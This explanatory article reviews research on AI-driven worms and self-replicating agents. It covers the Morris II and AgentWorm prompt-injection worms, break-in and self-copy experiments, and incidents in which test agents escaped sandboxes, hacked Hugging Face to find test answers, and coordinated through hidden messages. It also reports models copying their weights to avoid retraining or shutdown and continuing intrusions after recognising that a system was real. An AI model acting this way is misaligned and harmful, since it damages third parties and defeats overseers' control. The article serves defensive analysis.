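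A worm steered by a model is harder to predict than an ordinary one. The person who releases it may not know which machines it will attack or how, so they could target one company and seriously harm others. Not knowing this is unlikely to be much of an excuse. When Morris appealed his conviction, the court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause the damage.

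If the worm runs an open-weight model, no AI company can switch it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such a worm might keep running after the attacker's own server is shut down, but that defenders can still stop it from spreading by dividing the network into sections, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching software. Most of these defences are familiar from older worms.

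A self-copying instruction works differently because its target is the AI. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. Suppose an email assistant reads a message that contains an instruction to repeat the message in its replies. If it follows the instruction, the next person's assistant reads the same instruction. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with Morris II, named after the 1988 worm, in a controlled test with AI email assistants. Of the four, this is the closest to a virus in the strict sense, because the instruction is only text and can do nothing without an assistant to carry it out.

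Morris II lasted only as long as assistants kept coming across the infected message. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first released as *ClawWorm*) describes a more persistent attack on OpenClaw, a popular program for running a personal AI agent that can send messages and operate the owner's computer. The attack put its instruction in the agent's own settings, so the instruction survived a restart and kept spreading to other agents. The tests took place on a private network.

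Patching a computer's operating system does little against such an instruction, because the agent is using abilities that its owner gave it. OpenClaw already offered a sandbox, a closed-off area in which an agent can't reach the rest of the computer, and in the tests it stopped the attack completely. But none of the real-world setups that Zhang and colleagues examined had the controls that mattered switched on. A sandbox makes an agent less useful, which may be why people leave it off.

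These instructions have their own weaknesses. Language models tend to paraphrase, so an instruction can become garbled as agents pass it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also describes existing examples as tied to one platform and unable to adapt to another by themselves. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt theirs before it worked on a second, independently written platform.

The last possibility is an AI system that copies itself to serve an aim of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. No person would have to intend harm, and the system might not either, since the damage could be a side effect. According to UK AISI, the British institute that tests AI models, the system would have to obtain its own weights, install itself on new machines, find money or computing power, and keep itself running on those machines. A company can make the first step very difficult by guarding the weights of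 a private model, but a system built on an open-weight model could download them as easily as anyone else could.

An AI that can do these things may not be inclined to do them. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, people told the agents to copy the models. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw it more as a sign of what tools criminals could use than as AI escaping human control. The article also cites a 2025 study arguing that a system's goals and its access to tools and networks matter far more than whether it can copy itself. Developers can try to train a model to have no such aim, and can limit its access in case the training fails. If a copy escaped anyway, defenders would have to contain it much as they would an AI worm, by isolating the machines it ran on and cutting off its access to others.

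## How far have experiments brought such a virus?

Researchers have built AI systems that break into other machines, install working copies of themselves and carry on from those copies. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable, and nobody was defending them. The results show what AI can do under easy conditions, and security experts disagree about how much harder a real network would be.

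### Early tests of separate skills

In 2023, AI agents could do very little of this. METR tested four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks relevant to an AI copying itself and continuing to run without human help. The tasks ranged from searching a computer's files for a password to targeted phishing. The agents could use a computer and the internet, but they completed only the easiest tasks. METR expected that further training could make agents built on the same models substantially more competent, so these results were weak evidence about what the next year's agents would do.

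In 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, a larger collection of 86 tasks in 20 groups, and tested five leading models on it. UK AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. They were better at obtaining computing power than at installing themselves on it and staying there.

One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, but this is less alarming than it sounds. The score counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds only once in 15 attempts would score about 50%. The models also did each task separately, whereas an AI that had to complete a series of them would fail if it got stuck on any one.

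Even so, scores on such tests rose quickly. Air and colleagues cite a UK AISI finding that the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Over roughly the same period, two leading companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

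### Copying onto a machine the AI can already use

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole copying process instead of its parts. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected 32 language models to the same general-purpose software, which let each model plan and run commands. They told each system to copy itself to another device, without saying how, and gave it ten trials. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran separately, had the same functions as the original and answered requests.

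Eleven of the 32 systems managed it. The smallest had about 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% for a model with 123 billion weights. But the 10% is one success in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on tasks related to replication and found that the models could do only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues present their result as contradicting this, but the tests differed in that the Fudan systems already had access to the device they were copying themselves to and did not have to find a machine or break into one. Both devices were also containers (sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers) on one physical server.

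The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* had raised a similar point about an earlier paper from the same university, which reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models. The post noted that those models had copied themselves only to a separate file system, and it found gaps in the paper's statistics.

Pan and colleagues also tried harder conditions. Some systems copied themselves to devices that lacked software they needed. Others avoided shutdown when instructed to avoid it. In some trials, a system working on an unrelated task found out that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. These were individual successes, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how common it is.

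In 2026 Pan's experiments moved on to penetration and spreading. With a little prompting, models broke into remote computers and chose to copy themselves there to gain more resources. Pan considers this a good reason to assess the risk before companies deploy more autonomous agents, but does not think it proves that uncontrolled spread is about to happen.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together in May 2026. Each run had an attacking machine and a target. The target had the GPUs needed to run a model and hosted a web application with one easily exploited flaw. In the prompt, the researchers named the target and told the agent to break in and install a working copy, but they did not reveal the flaw. The agents could run any command without asking for approval.

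The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model that the researchers had placed on the attacking machine. The much-quoted 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it spread Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | What it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Share of all runs | Share without refusals |
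|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |
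| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% within a year came from improvement in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4, the oldest Claude model tested, already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it usually failed afterwards, while transferring the weights or getting the copied model to work. Opus 4.6 was much better at these later steps, which are closer to system administration than to hacking. Because Opus 4 already broke in every time, the test was too easy to measure any progress in breaking in.

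Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do. If refusals are counted, someone who asked GPT-5.4 to do this with the experiment's prompts would have succeeded in about 15% of runs. But the refusals were unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against one target, never against another, and 78% of the time at the next stage.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves again. Excluding refusals, copies of Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy on a second target in 9% of runs and on a third in 6%. The researchers started each of these stages from a saved working copy, so a chain that had to complete every stage without help would succeed less often.

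In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy there did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help, and then the researchers stopped it. Each machine had a different flaw, but the researchers had chosen their order in advance. The demonstration shows that such a chain can happen, but doesn't measure how often it would.

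Palisade also built a public simulator that extends these results to an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, one Claude agent in the simulation produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which means the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, because a real agent would have to find machines both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model, and stronger defences would stop most attempts.

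The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly was less impressed. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that he pointed out that the researchers had placed the flaws deliberately and that malware has been spreading copies of itself for decades. He agreed that using a local language model was new, since as far as he knew nobody had done that outside a laboratory.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

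Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, asked in June 2026 whether one AI worm could get into many kinds of machine without knowing their flaws in advance. Their isolated network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and devices such as cameras. Each had at least one flaw. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The machines could all reach each other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

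The worm used one open-weight model from 2025. The researchers did not retrain the model, but they surrounded it with a lot of supporting software, including a store of information about known flaws and ready-made tools for copying the worm. Without those tools, the model kept making errors when installing itself. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and did not intervene during the runs.

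On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4. Reports of the study give several different success rates, mostly because the rates are percentages of different totals.

| Rate | What the worm did | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | Identified the flaw | All attempts |
| 44% | Gained administrator control | All attempts |
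| 88% | Started a copy of itself | Machines it controlled |
| 70% | Gained administrator control (23.1 machines) | All 33 machines |
| 61.8% | Started a copy of itself (20.4 machines) | All 33 machines |
| 68.8% | Installed itself and its language model | 32 separate tests with administrator access supplied |

Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported that the worm exploited nearly three-quarters of the network, which matches the 73.8% given by Guan and colleagues. But 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be a share of the 31.3 flaws the worm found, not of the network, because 23.1 divided by 31.3 is 73.8%.

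The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the success rate for a full attack at about 37%, close to the roughly 39% obtained by multiplying the 44% by the 88%. This rate is the chance that one attempt ends with a working copy, so it is lower than the share of the network that the worm reached after a week of attempts. Guan and colleagues also give exploitation rates of 52% for published flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses. These are higher than 44% because they count every machine equally, which gives less weight to machines on which the worm failed many times.

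To control 23.1 machines in a week at a success rate of 44%, the worm must have made about 53 attempts, or 1.6 for each machine on the network. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the language model. It made up for its many failures by trying again, often from a different copy.

In 66% of failed attempts to take control, the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable approach but then made an error in the attack code. It had particular trouble with web applications and Windows. Better models make fewer such errors, so the 44% probably underestimates what the same design could do with a newer model.

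Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. It had access to the published information about the flaws, which included instructions for exploiting two of them.

The researchers had not told the worm to improve itself, but several times it rewrote its own code after an attempt failed, in some cases to get round security controls on the machine it was using. They had put the containment barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them.

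The main runs left out an important step, which was running the language model on captured machines. Instead, the worm sent its queries to GPUs outside the test network, which gave each run about as much computing power as if the worm had already captured a few GPU machines. The researchers tested the missing step separately by giving the worm administrator access to a GPU machine and having it install both itself and the model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. When it could keep using the outside GPUs, it installed itself in 30 of 32.

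The claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power therefore rests on combining two experiments. The Palisade agents did break in and install a model in the same run, but on much easier targets. Together, the two studies cover the whole process, but neither shows a worm doing all of it on a varied network.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the Toronto study stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. This seems right, since the worm did nothing to conceal itself. The study will also be hard for outsiders to repeat, because Guan and colleagues have withheld the model's name and the worm's code, though they are setting up a process to vet researchers who ask for access. Palisade, by contrast, published its code and the transcripts of its runs.

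David Lie, a Toronto professor who gave the team feedback but did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop defences sooner.

### TV boxes and simulated devices

Relatively few machines can run a worm that needs powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two experiments that are easy to confuse.

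In one experiment, researchers split a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together the boxes ran it, though slowly. The researchers divided up the model themselves, so the experiment tested whether such hardware can run a model, not whether a worm could capture the hardware.

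In the other experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. None of the smaller open-weight models completed the whole process.

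The small models were good at some of the steps. One with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. So a worm's copies might get better at the work as it spreads, without anyone retraining the model.

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying systems might be possible soon afterwards. This estimate is rough. It is also based on a simplified test, so a small model that passed might not be able to spread through real homes.

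Even a successful worm of this kind would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two months, as long as the worm kept finding devices it could enter. People would then have weeks to notice the worm, but it would be hard to remove because the devices belong to millions of different owners.

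Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, rejected the conclusions the next day. Nolan quotes his complaint that the researchers "engineered" the experiment to succeed. They used their own testing software to launch the AI programs, instructed the programs to spread, and targeted machines that required no password or login.

The missing login is the most serious of these problems. A worm has to get into a machine before it can do anything else there, and this experiment skipped that step. Some household devices have such poor security that getting in might be easy, but the experiment can't show how many. It matters less that people launched the programs and told them to spread, since a criminal would do the same with a worm. Kurtzer's objection rules out any claim that small AI worms are ready to spread through household devices. Zhou and Freeman claimed instead that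 such worms may be months away, and the experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Planted flaws and absent defenders

The objection that researchers planted the flaws hardly applies to the Fudan study of 2025 or the Anthropic one, which did not test breaking in. It is a strong objection to the Palisade study, whose targets each had a single easy flaw and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

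In the Toronto study, Guan and colleagues set up 33 machines with different software and gave them flaws from public lists of weaknesses that are common or that attackers already use. The flaws were therefore realistic, and the worm had to work out which flaw each machine had. The network was less realistic, since every machine on it was vulnerable. If the worm could exploit only one machine in ten, it would spend most of its time on machines it couldn't enter.

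Palisade's agents also knew which machine to attack. The Toronto worm had to find its own targets, but only inside one network. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for an AI worm today is probably finding GPU machines on the internet that are both reachable and vulnerable, though their experiment did not test this.

These studies leave the objection about monitoring unanswered, because no defender in them isolated a machine, cancelled a password or repaired a flaw during the attack. Air and colleagues argue that real defenders would be too slow, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need ten days to notice an intruder. But the ten-day figure, from the security company Mandiant, covers intruders of all kinds, many of whom try hard to stay hidden. An agent that copies more than 100 gigabytes and then starts a language model on somebody else's GPU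 is much easier for anyone monitoring the machine to notice.

The Toronto worm left consistent traces on the network that defenders could have used to detect it, though a version built to hide might leave fewer. Guan and colleagues say that even basic division of the network into separate sections would have substantially limited the worm's reach. An experiment with a divided network and an active defender would show how much of the 61.8% would remain under those conditions.

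### Files too large to hide

Experts who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade study thought the models' size was the biggest practical problem. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. The largest model that Palisade's agents copied was about 119 gigabytes.

The experiments have weakened this objection. The Toronto worm could spread to machines that did not hold the model, and 28 of its 33 targets had no GPU. In the Palisade study, Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 at producing a working copy, although it runs on a single GPU and is less than a quarter of the size of Qwen3.5-122B. Anthropic's TV boxes suggest that attackers might eventually not need powerful GPUs.

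Each of these solutions has a drawback. Machines without a model depend on others that have one, and a smaller model makes more mistakes. A model spread over 15 cheap computers is slow, and it might stop working if a few owners unplugged theirs.

Suitable GPUs are not especially rare. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. But many of these sit in large data centres with professional security staff, so a worm could reach and enter far fewer of them.

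An agent might also copy itself without copying the language model it runs on. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post, points out that text files totaling about 50 kilobytes define agents such as OpenClaw. These files are more than two million times smaller than Palisade's largest model. The copy would still need a language model, however, and a company could cut off its access to a commercial one.

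### Prompts that ask for it

The remaining objection is that people told the systems to spread. The Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic researchers all gave their agents that aim. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, notes that researchers often have to put models in contrived situations, or prompt them in a specific way, before the models misbehave.

An experiment in which researchers tell an agent to spread is a fair test of what a criminal could do with an AI worm that uses the same model, because the criminal could give it the same instruction.

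The objection is much stronger against the worry that an AI system will copy itself for its own purposes. A capability test can't show that a model would try this on its own, and Air and colleagues say they measured only ability. They also cite UK AISI's finding that no model it tested tried to copy itself spontaneously, even as success rates on replication tasks rose to 60%.

Other research shows that models sometimes try to copy themselves without a direct order. Air and colleagues describe *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a system that let them copy themselves. They also cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its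 weights elsewhere in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

These situations were artificial, as was the one at Fudan in which a system learned that it would be shut down. The large gap between Greenblatt's trials and the control condition suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on what it believes about its situation. A low rate in ordinary tests is therefore reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about an agent that meets a threat to its task that its developers didn't think to test.

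## What have AI-run attacks done outside the laboratory?

Criminals and spies now use AI agents to carry out large parts of real break-ins, but as of early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed an AI worm outside a laboratory.

That second statement is based on a lack of reports. No agency seems to have looked for such a worm and reported finding none. Still, people who study the danger closely, such as Zhou and Freeman, described it in October as a future danger.

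The nearest thing to a lead on an AI-run worm outside the laboratory is SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. It reports that Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model competing goals in a shared programming job, and the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. That behaviour may only have been agents getting in each other's way, so the article doesn't establish that a worm has spread anywhere.

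### How hard would an AI worm be to notice?

A worm that spread as widely as WannaCry would be hard to miss, but a small one might go unnoticed. Investigators of a break-in find commands, stolen passwords and altered files, which can look the same whether a person or a language model chose each step. If a worm ran an open-weight model, no AI company would see its requests. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a criminal version of the Toronto worm could also disguise itself and erase its records.

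Organisations also miss much simpler intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into three organisations' systems during tests, in the earliest case in April. Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. A slow AI worm inside one company's network could therefore have escaped notice or passed for an ordinary break-in.

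### Shai-Hulud

The best-known recent worm spread without using an AI model. Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code they download from public registries. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared in npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm looked for passwords and access keys. If it found a key that let it publish packages, it added itself to the programmer's own packages, and anyone who installed those could pass it on. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 infected packages. A second version infected hundreds more that November.

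AI may have helped write Shai-Hulud. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought, with moderate confidence, that a language model had produced some of the code, partly because of its comments and emoji. But Shai-Hulud was a conventional worm that followed the same fixed instructions on every machine. It spread well because programmers routinely install code by people they don't know, and exploiting that habit doesn't require a language model.

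### What people still do in AI-run attacks

The most detailed public account of real AI-run attacks is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical. In most of these operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

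| Attackers | What the AI did | What people did | Some of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group | Ran phishing, carried out parts of the break-ins, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malicious software | Directed movement through networks, adjusted the agents' instructions | Theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Set general goals, demanded ransoms | Theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
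| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Looked for unknown software flaws around the clock, mapped foreign government networks | Built the system, used its results, took part in break-ins | Theft of student data from an education company |
| One French-speaking activist | Scouted targets, helped write an exploit, copied records | Chose political targets, gave the agents tasks | Theft of about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

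The Russian case shows how AI can weaken malware detection. Security companies update their products to recognise malicious software, and attackers then have to spend time changing it. This group's agents checked whether any product had detected the group's software and kept rebuilding it until none did. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

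In the ShinyHunters cases, the human attackers often didn't understand the networks they were stealing from. They gave the AI a general goal and let it study each network and work out what to do. The same ability separates an AI worm from a conventional one. One ShinyHunters attack went from a single stolen access key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The Chinese-speaking group came closest to automating the choice of targets. People chose the kinds of organisation to look for, and each round of scanning then added targets for the next. Anthropic also counted more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, from one month of the group's automated research. Some may not be real, because a model can report flaws that don't exist, but the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product by testing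 them in its own laboratory.

All these attackers used Claude, a private model, so Anthropic could ban them. Banning them was harder when they used somebody else's account. For a month, the activist used only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner pays for the AI, and the attack appears under the owner's name. So closing one account might not stop a worm running on a company's model.

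### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 attackers' accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those whose activity they could describe in enough detail. Of these, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, the part of an attack most like what a worm does.

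Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much harm followed or could have followed. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also saw more people asking for help with live break-ins.

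Counting hacking techniques would not have identified the most dangerous attacker. An espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only about 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little help.

These figures cover only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, so they exclude attackers who hide well or run open-weight models on their own machines. The 6.5% may therefore be too low for attackers in general. It is also already old, since the study ended in March 2026.

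### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees attacks made with any company's model. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the agency's report, on 24 November 2026, of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software originally designed to help companies test their own security, together with cheap open models or access to private models bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program in a break-in at the European Commission.

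AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks disabled services and others left a foothold from which agents or people could continue.

The timing makes the size of the rise harder to judge. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had warned, when it launched its annual report, that Britain could soon face an unprecedented number of incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote then that AI was helping companies find far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Martin's account and the later reported rise could both be accurate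 if attacks increased by much less than the number of newly found flaws, or if the reports from September and October took time to come in. Some organisations may also have become better at recognising an AI agent at work.

The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want. This fits Anthropic's cases, in which spies were after secrets and criminals were after money.

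It is only partly reassuring that the attack methods are "not novel". Many organisations have survived with old flaws because no attacker had got round to them. If AI makes it easy to try every organisation, those with old flaws will no longer be overlooked, and methods that defenders have known about for years could harm them.

### Tests that reached real systems

In several incidents in 2026, AI models broke into real systems during tests that asked them to break into practice networks, though nobody meant to attack the victims. AI companies and their partners run these tests to find out whether new models can hack, often with the usual safeguards switched off.

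The most serious case involved OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking such a test in July got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

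The test itself probably contributed to the break-in. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave messages for one another, and nearly all the tasks they discussed were among those 198. In one case an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and it paused. It continued after another agent posted "GO". Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

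An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't learn of its significance. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, and it took another day to connect the two events. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

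Much of this information comes from the company responsible, but outsiders have examined part of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found the three break-ins that the victims it reached had missed. Its prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open. Anthropic describes three different outcomes:

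- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. It carried on even after its reasoning identified the system as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then used to get further into that company's systems.
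- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. This fairly describes much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

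In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents. In a test run by Irregular, an outside testing company, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because its address matched the name of a fictional target. Anthropic had also used Irregular's practice networks in its three cases. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. In the other incident, UK AISI counted 19 times that models exceeded a test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither had a known victim. The Verge's *Rogue AI agents created fake online identities in another hacking attempt* identifies the other model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

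Independent researchers and reporters later found more rule-breaking that did less damage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, and that researchers had counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. A few days later, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) identified more than ten previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used, but said this use did not amount to hacking. OpenAI replied that it had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

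All these accidents together did much less known harm than criminals who deliberately used AI to steal. The accidents matter for the worm because agents found and attacked victims that no person had selected. But Anthropic says that Claude never copied itself out of a test, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes agents running commands on another company's servers, not a model installing itself there.

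### A future danger that became a current harm

AI-run hacking is now a current harm. The people whose identity records or political opinions the attackers stole are victims, just as Angela Lipps was, though most will probably never learn that AI was involved. Anyone who prioritizes current harms therefore has a reason to care about AI agents that break into computers, whatever they think of superintelligence.

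It is less clear how much of the harm AI added. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents, and the NCSC says the tools are ordinary ones. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people. If both are right, AI has mostly let more people carry out more attacks in less time. The additional attacks still harmed their victims, but investigators can't easily tell which attacks those were.

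The self-spreading worm has not developed as far. Several of its parts have appeared separately outside the laboratory. Criminals' agents have adapted to unfamiliar networks, attackers have run AI at their victims' expense, and Shai-Hulud has copied itself through hundreds of packages. No public case combines them, and criminals may see little reason to do so. The agents they direct already bring in data they can sell, and a worm that chooses its own victims is harder to control and more likely to attract the police.

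## How likely and how costly would an AI-enabled worm be?

Few people have tried to quantify this danger. One detailed attempt is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), from GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI. Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI enabled many more people to make the exploits a destructive worm needs, the expected damage would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

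Their model covers people using AI to write worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It excludes worms that change their own code after release, and so excludes AI worms, which reason about each target as they spread.

### What carries over to an AI worm

Some of the evidence applies to both conventional and AI-enabled worms. A hospital that loses its records suffers the same harm whether the worm followed fixed instructions or worked out its own way in. People's reasons for releasing a worm also don't depend much on how it chooses its attacks.

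Halstead and Righetti's estimate of how hard it would be to cause another WannaCry applies less well to an AI worm. They think the main obstacle is the *elite exploit*, which they define as one that takes over a machine without its user doing anything, gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers and works on more than 10 million machines. A conventional worm needs an exploit this powerful, but the Toronto worm used whatever weakness each machine had. Halstead and Righetti accept that worms which adapt after release might become dangerous before AI can make elite exploits, so their estimate of how likely an attack is may be too low for an AI worm.

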